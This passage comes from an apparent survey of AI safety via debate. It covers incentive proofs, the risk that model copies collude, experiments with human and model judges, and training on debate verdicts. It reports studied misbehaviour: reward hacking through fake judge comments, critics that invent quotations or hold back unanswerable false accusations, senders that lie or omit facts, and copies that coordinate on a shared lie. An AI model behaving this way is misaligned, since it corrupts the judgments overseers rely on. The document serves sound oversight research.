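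The shared preference also has to be weak. Sornwanee's proof assumes that ε is between −1/n² and 1/n², where n is the number of agents, so for two agents it must be between −0.25 and 0.25. If ε were below −0.5, the second agent would do better by going along with a lie than by exposing it. Even in the example with ε = −0.2, two agents who lie together get 0.5 each instead of 0.3. The agents stay honest because the second would gain by exposing a lie, and a pact between copies would remove that incentive.

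### Rewards that link the agents

Bergemann and colleagues study three ways to use one AI agent to discipline another. One, having a weak agent monitor a stronger one, doesn't fit two equally capable copies. The other two, coupling the agents' rewards and scoring their reports against each other, fit better, but both run into problems when the agents are copies.

To see how coupling works, suppose two agents each choose a number, and the designer wants both numbers to equal the true value θ. The agents prefer θ + b₁ and θ + b₂. The designer doesn't know the biases b₁ and b₂, but knows that they have opposite signs and how to calculate one from the other.

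Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that depend only on the gap between the two numbers. The agents then choose

θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁),

where η is a positive number that the designer can make as small as they like. For example, if the biases are 1 and −1 and η is 0.1, the agents choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1 instead of θ + 1 and θ − 1. The gap between their numbers reveals the biases, and the rewards cancel most of their effect.

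Two copies have the same bias, so the designer has no difference between biases to use. If both biases are 1, both agents choose θ + 1 with or without these rewards. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the designer doesn't know how the biases are related.

The scoring method rates agents' reports about themselves, such as their abilities, preferences or information, by how well each report predicts the other agent's. In the paper's example, each agent privately sees a signal, H or L. An agent that sees H thinks the other has a two-in-three chance of also seeing H, while an agent that sees L is certain that the other saw H. An agent that sees H has an expected score of 5/9 if it reports H and 1/3 if it lies. An agent that sees L has an expected score of 1 if it reports L and 7/9 if it lies. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases, and the designer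 can multiply the scores until this difference outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying.

This works only if agents with different information or preferences have different beliefs about each other, and the designer knows what those beliefs are. The rewards must also have no upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues argue that rewards in AI training cost nothing to increase, unlike payments to people. They also cite experiments in which scoring models against each other recovered most of the accuracy lost to deceptive training.

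But the proof shows only that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and there may be others. Suppose two copies share a hidden bias and each knows the other is identical. If both report that they are unbiased, each report predicts the other perfectly, and both score the same as they would for telling the truth. Two copies might arrive at this lie just by reasoning in the same way, whereas unrelated debaters would have to coordinate on it.

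### Opponents with different biases

A more direct remedy is to use models whose biases differ. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each slightly biased towards its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are two models and two drugs, X and Y. One model's utility is the patient's health, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes X. The other's is the same, except that the 0.2 is added for Y. The average of the two utilities is the patient's health plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the biases cancel.

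In general, Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the models' payoffs differs from the user's own payoff by at most ε, apart from a constant. (This ε measures how badly the average fits, and has nothing to do with Sornwanee's.) They also assume that any one model could tell the user enough to make the best decision. In every equilibrium, the user then gets at least

(payoff with a perfectly aligned model) − 2ε.

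To see why, suppose an equilibrium leaves the user much worse off than this. Any of the models could switch to telling the user everything, and in equilibrium none would gain by it. The weighted average of their payoffs therefore wouldn't rise either. But that average nearly matches the user's payoff, which would rise a lot, so no such equilibrium can exist.

Averaging two copies of the drug X model gives the same model. The best ε is then 0.1, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.2, the same as with one copy. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to many users, and there too the providers have to be misaligned in sufficiently different ways.

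Different prompts might create some of this variety. In one experiment, Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt to stand in for a person's values, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and used each version to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of the rephrased versions matched the original prompt's judgments much better than any single version did. But rephrasing a prompt can't be expected to cancel a bias in the model's weights, since every version has it. The theorem also assumes that each model acts alone, without colluding, and converses in a fixed way that the user knows.

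### Opponents from different companies

Models from different developers are less likely to share a hidden aim, but they still could, since developers use similar data and methods. It is less clear that using different developers prevents shared mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the low correlation came from pairing a leading model with a much weaker one. In a debate between two such models, the weaker one might often lose even when it was right.

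Different models also know different things, so the second debater may be unable to expose everything the first one hides. If only one of them knows from its training that a certain server address belongs to criminals, line 400 may look harmless to its opponent. The designers then lose the main advantage of using copies. The best speaking order can also change, as D'Agostino and Seidmann found for debaters with different evidence.

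*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested AI judges from four model families, and all four favoured answers from their own family. If the judge is related to only one debater, that debater has an unfair advantage. Two copies of one model would at least benefit equally from this bias.

### What independence should mean

Some safety proposals need independent AI models. AISI lists an open problem here, which is to find the precise definition of independence that would make these proposals work as intended. Models with different company names aren't necessarily independent, and two answers that look different may come from models with the same weaknesses.

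Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that the definition should depend on the failure that a second model is supposed to prevent. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used two measures of how different each pair of models was. The first compared the meaning of the answers. The second compared patterns in the text, using how well a compression program could shorten two answers together. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

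Shared failure beyond chance was lower for pairs whose text patterns differed more, while differences in meaning hardly mattered. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, it fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after adjusting for ability and meaning.

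Such a measure could help designers avoid pairing debaters that make the same mistakes. But the debaters also have to know the same facts, and a measure of overall difference might penalize them for that. The measure also can't detect a shared aim. Neither model gains anything from a wrong answer on a benchmark, so their errors could be independent on all ten and both could still keep quiet about line 400.

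## Judged debates between language models

The simplest way to test debate is to prompt existing language models to argue, without training them on the verdict, and count how often a judge picks the right answer. The debaters are often two copies of the same model. Researchers usually compare the result with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most of these studies, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

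### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI debaters. Both debaters read a science fiction story. One had to defend the right answer to a question about it, and the other a wrong answer. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as exact.

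In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with two copies of GPT-4-Turbo but kept the assigned sides, hidden stories and checked quotations. The two copies argued simultaneously in each of three rounds. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts, and the researchers used the one that a separate scoring model rated most persuasive.

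| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge's unaided guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 2023 GPT-4 debaters may have failed to beat consultancy because they were bad at finding evidence. They quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

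These experiments mostly test whether debaters can bring out facts that the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro with assigned sides, and most of the judges were weaker models. When only the debaters could read an article, judges answered more accurately with a debate than unaided, but no more accurately than judges who could also read the article. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none.

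Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues consider this a weak comparison because the consultant is made to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that consultancy can encourage judges to trust a machine too readily. A more informative test lets the models choose which answer to defend. In that test, Kenton and colleagues found that a lone consultant convinced judges equally well whether its choice was right or wrong, but judges rejected its wrong choices much more often when it had an opponent.

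### When the judge can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* goes further and assigns no sides. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then says whether it agrees with the solution, and both defend their positions in two simultaneous rounds. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. Both can win if they agree, so the game isn't zero-sum. The baseline is a proposer that defends its answer without a critic.

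The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and incorrect ones. Adding a critic raised it by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, and made no clear difference for the other two. One of these gains fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what it said. In one failed pairing, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B debated and the smaller gpt-oss-20B judged. A review of the judge's correct verdicts found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. It seems to have summarised what the critic said instead of checking it. With only five pairings, though, it is hard to separate these two conditions from a general difference in ability.

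Further rounds made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, 94 to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first response. For problems like these, one independent check may be enough, with the rest of the debate only adding expense.

### Human judges with opinions and biases

Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories partly so that judges would have no prior opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Debate's advantage was much larger for judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), who most needed correcting.

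In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) held debates on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued simultaneously for assigned answers. Neither debater had a text that the judge couldn't see, so their advantage over the judge came from general knowledge and ability. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

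Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by only nine points, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

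Language models did less well as judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just misses statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When an automated judge already knows most of the answers, hearing a skilled liar can reduce its accuracy more than hearing the reply improves it.

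The liar may also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, language models wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the full story, but the 369 human judges saw only the debate. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to facts from its opening. On average, this moved 8.6% of judges towards that side, whether or not that side was right. Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way.

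Across all the detective debates, judges named the real culprit only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. By contrast, Carro and colleagues found that judges were right 61% of the time overall after a debate, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A judge's confidence may therefore help predict accuracy in some kinds of debate but not in others.

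### What happens when debaters take turns

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, from October 2025, compares sequential and simultaneous debates directly. Its questions are subjective, so it measures persuasion and not accuracy. One asks whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The experiment had several steps:

1. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered 300 questions repeatedly and in different wordings. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which every model held a steady view.
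2. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own view. It then chose a side, and its opponent got the other.
3. The debaters spoke three times each, in about 200 words per turn. The second saw each of the first's arguments before replying.
4. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the more convincing side. It had instructions to be objective, and did not play the character that the debater had read about.

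In the simultaneous version, neither debater saw the other's current argument. Both models argued both sides, and the judge read each debate twice with the arguments in opposite orders.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models often abandoned their own view to take the judge's side when they were given a description of the judge, but rarely did so without one. Claude and Gemini switched more readily without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more readily with one.

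In sequential debates, the second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the time overall. Each pairing had 290 debates, so in an even contest the second debater would rarely win more than about 162.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it usually rated the arguments against it as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they question how far this comparison holds.

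The judge's own opinions could explain the mismatch more simply. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge shares most of the debaters' views, a model that argues for what it believes is usually arguing for what the judge already thinks, and could win with a worse argument. This would be bad for debate, because the result would depend on the judge's prior beliefs and not on the debater's sincerity.

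The second debater may similarly have won partly because it had the easier case. The first debater always chose its side after reading about a judge who disagreed with it, so it often gave up the side it believed in. That left its opponent with the side that the models, and probably the real judge, already favoured.

### Strategy or reading habits

In the economic models, speaking second can help because a debater sees the opponent's evidence before choosing what to disclose. The October 2025 debates were mostly about moral choices, so there was little evidence to disclose. The second debater's advantage there was an extra rebuttal, since it could answer all three of its opponent's turns and the first debater could answer only two.

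Judges can also favour one side because of the order in which they read the arguments. Khan and colleagues found strong order biases in language model judges, and had them read every debate in both orders to cancel the effect. This works for simultaneous debates but not for sequential ones, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers.

The detective debates favoured the first speaker instead. Human judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Without rhetorical rewriting, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. A plan written beforehand fixed the evidence each side would use, so the second speaker couldn't adapt its disclosures to what the first had shown. If the gap is a real order effect, it probably comes from how people read the debates.

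The accuracy gap between the two speaking orders could come entirely from differences in difficulty between the stories. There were only four stories. The truthful side spoke first in two and second in the other two, and the order within a story never changed. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Separating the effect of order from that of difficulty would require running each story in both orders, not recruiting more judges.

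Group discussions without a judge also tend to favour whoever speaks first, at least initially. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discuss a question in turn and the majority answer wins. When a strong model spoke before two weak ones rather than after them, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models leaned towards the politics of whichever partisan spoke first, but this effect had mostly faded by their closing remarks. Neither result shows what an outside judge would do, because the later speakers are also the voters.

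A better experiment would assign sides at random and run the same questions in both formats. Suppose the debater whose argument the judge reads second wins 55% of simultaneous debates and 65% of sequential ones. Neither debater in a simultaneous debate has seen the other's current argument, so the 5 points above 50% would come from the judge favoring whichever argument it reads second. The other 10 points would come from being able to reply. Testing the economists' explanation would also require giving the debaters facts they could choose to hide.

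### What language models leave out

Most debate experiments record only the verdict, but Michael and colleagues also examined the wrong verdicts to see what had happened to the evidence. In 52% of the errors in human consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. These percentages come from only about 25 errors in each format, but they suggest that adding an opponent changes why evidence goes missing, from a consultant hiding it to an honest debater overlooking it or not realising that it matters.

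Debaters also revealed less of the story than consultants did (3.5% compared with 5.8%), even though judges were more accurate in debates. Michael and colleagues think judges needed fewer quotations because they could rely on claims the opponent had failed to refute.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, measured omission directly, in a game with one sender and one receiver. The sender is a language model acting for a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver is able to check. The sender decides which facts to state and whether to state them truthfully, and each fact it mentions slightly lowers its score. The receiver, another language model, can make only a few checks, and each one lowers its own score. It then estimates all the facts, including those the sender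 left out. The sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. The table shows the share of information each sender left out, weighted by how much each fact mattered to the sender's payoff.

| Sender | Left out, 12 facts | Left out, 24 facts | Average payoff, 12 facts | Average payoff, 24 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
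| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 54% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 60% | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Every sender left out more when it had more facts to report, and the two that left out the most also earned the least. The receivers were not very suspicious of silence, even though this pattern looks like unravelling. With 12 facts, they estimated the missing ones only slightly below average. With 24, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini deducted almost nothing for them, much like the naive buyer in the used phone example.

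Some of this leniency may be reasonable. Because each statement reduces the sender's payoff by some amount, a sender may skip a fact because it isn't worth mentioning. The senders also wanted the receiver to be accurate about some facts and too optimistic about others, so a missing fact wasn't always bad news. Gemini's low payoff may have had more to do with its arguments, which scored about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

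Mahmud and colleagues then changed how much the receiver could check, using Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, Grok lied and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok stated, Grok almost stopped lying but left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate in this last case. This suggests that checking quotations in an AI debate is worthwhile, but that it leads debaters to omit facts instead of misstating them.

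The game has no opposing sender who could supply the missing facts. Adding one would make it a direct test of disclosure in debate, since the researchers know every fact and how much it matters. They could then count what each side conceals and how much of that the other side reveals. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly counts the distinct facts that human and AI persuaders disclose, but its persuaders have no opponent either.

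In Wu and Ye's experiment on people, two competing senders revealed more than a single sender did, which gives some reason to expect that a debater would disclose more when facing a rival. But the senders chose how informative a test would be before seeing its result, whereas a debater decides whether to mention an unfavorable fact it already knows.

### Debaters that nobody has trained to win

Proofs about debate apply once both debaters have found their best strategies, which a model following a prompt probably hasn't done. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues had to tell their debaters to argue consistently,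 because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing stronger debaters. As they selected more persuasive drafts, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The debaters also improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. This is encouraging, but choosing the best of 16 drafts can yield only arguments the model already produces fairly often. Training on millions of verdicts could teach the model tricks it would almost never produce otherwise, including ones that work on a particular judge.

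Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, and that reading the transcripts is unlikely to reveal one. The finding that rebuttals add nothing applies only to models that haven't trained against each other. A trained proposer might learn to write solutions that look correct when the critic first reads them, and the later rounds could then matter.

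A prompted model may also volunteer a fact that hurts its case because its earlier training rewarded candour. Researchers have to reward a model for winning the verdict, and track what it stops mentioning, to find out whether it would learn to withhold evidence it doesn't need, as the prosecutor does in D'Agostino and Seidmann's trial.

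## Training models on the outcome of debates

A proof that honest argument is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it. Training starts from a particular model and changes it a little at a time, towards whatever has just won, so it may reach a different equilibrium or never settle. The direct test of whether a protocol rewards honesty is therefore to reward a model for winning debates and see what it learns.

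*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. Three of its claims concern equilibrium: a pair of models close to a global equilibrium exists, training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global. At a local equilibrium, no small change to either model would help that model, while at a global one no change of any size would. The proofs about protocols can't establish the second and third claims, which depend on the training run.

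### How one training step works

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. Each step goes roughly like this:

1. The first debater reads a problem, reasons in private and writes out a solution.
2. The second debater, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
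3. A weaker model acts as the judge. It reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The first debater's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the second debater's is 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, they get 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The training algorithm tries several versions of one debater's turn, plays each version to the end, and adjusts the model's weights so that the better-rewarded versions become more likely.

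This is self-play, so each debater's opponent changes as it does. The judge's weights stay fixed.

Nobody checks the judge's verdicts against the true answers during training, so the judge's errors go into the reward. Random errors mostly average out over many debates, but systematic ones don't. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then get 0.5 more reward on average. Now suppose some phrase makes the judge accept 95% of solutions, right or wrong. A wrong solution with the phrase gets more reward on average than a correct one without it, and once the model uses the phrase every time, being right adds nothing to the reward. Researchers call exploiting the judge's errors in this way reward hacking.

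An opponent gains by exposing such a trick, which is the main reason to expect debate to help. But the opponent can also learn tricks that make the judge reject correct solutions.

### Better evidence, but little use of replies

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt at Anthropic that didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The first success came from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the familiar setup in which two debaters with assigned sides can read a story and the judge can't. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and spoke simultaneously in two rounds. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts.

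At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played out the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge ended up in that debater's answer. If the two final confidences were r₀ and r₁, the training target was to prefer the first version with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

For example, confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of about 80%.

Training raised the model's win rate against an average version of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four points, although the reward never used the correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who argue without an opponent. Training made the consultants more convincing too, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

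| What the judge reads | Accuracy, averaged over stages of training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The trained debaters quoted 96% more of the story than they had before this stage of training. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. So a reward for winning increased disclosure when there was an opponent.

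But the debaters quoted evidence for their own side, and their replies seem to have contributed little. Two consultants who never saw each other's arguments did almost as well as two debaters, and one-round debates, which leave no room for replies, were as accurate as two-round ones. The sides were also fixed in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model trained to win learns to choose the true answer.

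### A critic that stops conceding

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the first debater chooses its own answer, so training can make its answers more or less accurate. They compared training through debate with training on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
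| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but the difference afterwards matters more. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic, and it did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the model didn't learn these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. This is a substantial advantage on questions with no known answers, where nobody could tell when to stop training.

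However, the second debater did not become more honest. It was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and never misleads the judge. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over things like whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. This happened because the reward favors quibbling over conceding. If the solution is correct and the second debater says so, all eight votes will probably go to the first debater and the second will earn nothing, whereas a quibble that wins one vote earns 0.125. Second debaters prompted to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way.

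In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Giving the first debater a rebuttal made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable but made no difference with the normal judge.

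*Building an Empirical Science of AI Debate*, a project from the Winter 2026 round of the MATS research programme, had similar trouble. Its debaters also trained on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The first debater's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, when its opponent could no longer reply.

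*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, by a former competitive debater, describes this as holding back the most valuable critique until the end. That would be a familiar advantage of speaking last. But if the critique is unfounded, the critic is holding back a false accusation, which is more effective when nobody can answer it.

The first debater improved even under such a bad judge because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions but 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average.

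Commenters on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* propose that the judge ignore new arguments in the last turn, that both debaters make their final statements at the same time, or that either debater be allowed to give up some reward in exchange for another round. The first proposal requires a judge that can tell a new argument from a reply. Carro and colleagues review the training results so far and still regard exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

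### Does the critic have to train as well?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training with less computation. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, then calculated what would happen if each debater picked the best of several drafts. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no clear further gain.

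This suggests that a fixed critic is enough, but when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that didn't train alongside the first debater, the results were no better than with no critic. The results may differ because of the amount of optimisation. Long training could teach the first debater to get past a critic that never changes, while picking from ten or twenty drafts probably can't. Arcadia Alignment's sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

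It is hard to tell from win rates whether the two debaters have stopped improving, because both can get better while the score stays level. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The second debater stopped clearly improving about 25% of the way through training and the first at about 40%, with no sign that the two were cycling through strategies. This is decent evidence of a local equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium is global, since a very different way of arguing might still beat both.

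### When the debaters hardly learn

Guan and Hou (2026) report a much worse result in *When Debate Fails*. They trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which the second debater estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and the first looks for a wrong estimate.

Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a question about a story was correct. Commercial models (gpt-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) judged the debate by checking the last subclaim several times and taking a majority vote. Both debaters started as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but each then had its own weights.

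For a subclaim that the second debater gave probability p, its reward was

−(y − p)²,

where y is 1 if the judging models found the subclaim true and 0 if they found it false. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, and it rewards honest probabilities. The first debater's reward encouraged it to find subclaims with wrong estimates and to reach correct final answers. The second debater updated in each of up to 100 rounds of training and the first in every fifth, in line with the theory's advice that the second should adapt faster.

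According to the abstract, the debaters "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or collapse into equilibria that convey no information. The measured effects are milder than this description suggests.

| What the theory needs | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The second debater gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60% |
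| Subclaims support the claim above them | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Each debater learns a good response to the other | The first debater hardly changed, and its average reward was negative or near zero |
| The final check is reliable | The verdicts were noisy and only weakly related to the truth |

In a sample debate, the second debater's estimates were uninformative, staying close to 0.5 at every level. But the first debater won only occasionally, apparently by chance, so there is little sign that it had learned to exploit anything. Calling the outcome an equilibrium also seems generous when one of the models had barely changed from its initial state.

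Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. Incoherent subclaims make the final check noisier, so the second debater has a harder time learning good estimates, and the first debater then gets no clear signal about what works. They argue that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale.

### What the failure counts against

The result is weak evidence against the theory of prover-estimator debate, as Guan and Hou accept. The theory's guarantee holds near an equilibrium and for stable arguments, and the experiment had neither. The rewards also differed from the protocol's. The second debater learned directly from the judging models' verdicts on its subclaims, so the game wasn't zero-sum.

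It is hard to blame the second debater's failure on strategic incentives, because it had the answers to learn from and still didn't improve. If it can tell true subclaims from false ones only 60% of the time, the scoring rule favours estimates near 50%. Always putting 60% on its best guess carries an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.33 for always putting 90% on its best guess. Estimates near 50% could therefore be honest admissions of ignorance.

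An opponent that says 50% to everything should be easy to beat. A first debater that knew which subclaims were true could pick a true one and say the estimate was too low. The first debater didn't learn to do this, which suggests that it couldn't tell which subclaims were true either, or that it didn't train for long enough. Training updated it only about 20 times, once every five rounds, and penalized it for moving away from the original model.

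Larger versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, which is the best evidence for Guan and Hou's view that scale isn't the cause. But the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds, and Guan and Hou list small models and limited computing power among their study's limitations. Kenton and colleagues' much more capable model did learn from debate, though with a simpler protocol. Weak models and too little training therefore seem the most likely causes. Guan and Hou's experiment also had only shallow debates and no deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

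Guan and Hou suggest making the final check reliable first, then training the second debater on coherent subclaims, and only then letting the two train together. That seems sensible, but it requires subclaims whose truth somebody already knows.

### Whether learning should reach the honest equilibrium

Little theory exists on training models on the outcome of debates. Earlier work showed that debaters who follow certain learning rules reach an equilibrium on average, but assumed that the equilibrium answer is correct. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Their debaters don't know how the judge decides, and see a verdict after each debate but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the first debater proposes across these debates.

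One of their examples has a single question, repeated T times, whose answer is either 0 or 1. The first debater states an answer and chooses between two arguments, one of which is decisive. The judge always gives the true answer after hearing the decisive argument, but gives whichever answer the second debater names after hearing the other. Neither debater knows which argument is decisive.

The first debater picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination when it loses. If the second debater always names the opposite answer, every wrong combination fails, and the first debater finds the right one after 1.5 losses on average. If the second debater instead repeats whatever the first one says, the judge accepts the wrong answer when it comes with the indecisive argument. The first debater starts with that combination with probability 1/4, and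 it then keeps it and is wrong in all T rounds.

The second debater's agreeable strategy can count as optimal if strategies are judged by their worst case. In that case, the opponent always uses the decisive argument and the second debater loses every round whatever it says, so all its strategies are equally good. Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising regret instead, which excludes losses that the second debater couldn't have avoided. The total regret of the two debaters then limits the number of wrong answers.

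This problem may not be serious in practice. Ordinary training rewards the second debater for doing better against its actual opponent, not against the worst imaginable one, and unavoidable losses don't affect which of its replies does best. In the example, the second debater would learn to disagree as long as it sometimes tried disagreeing.

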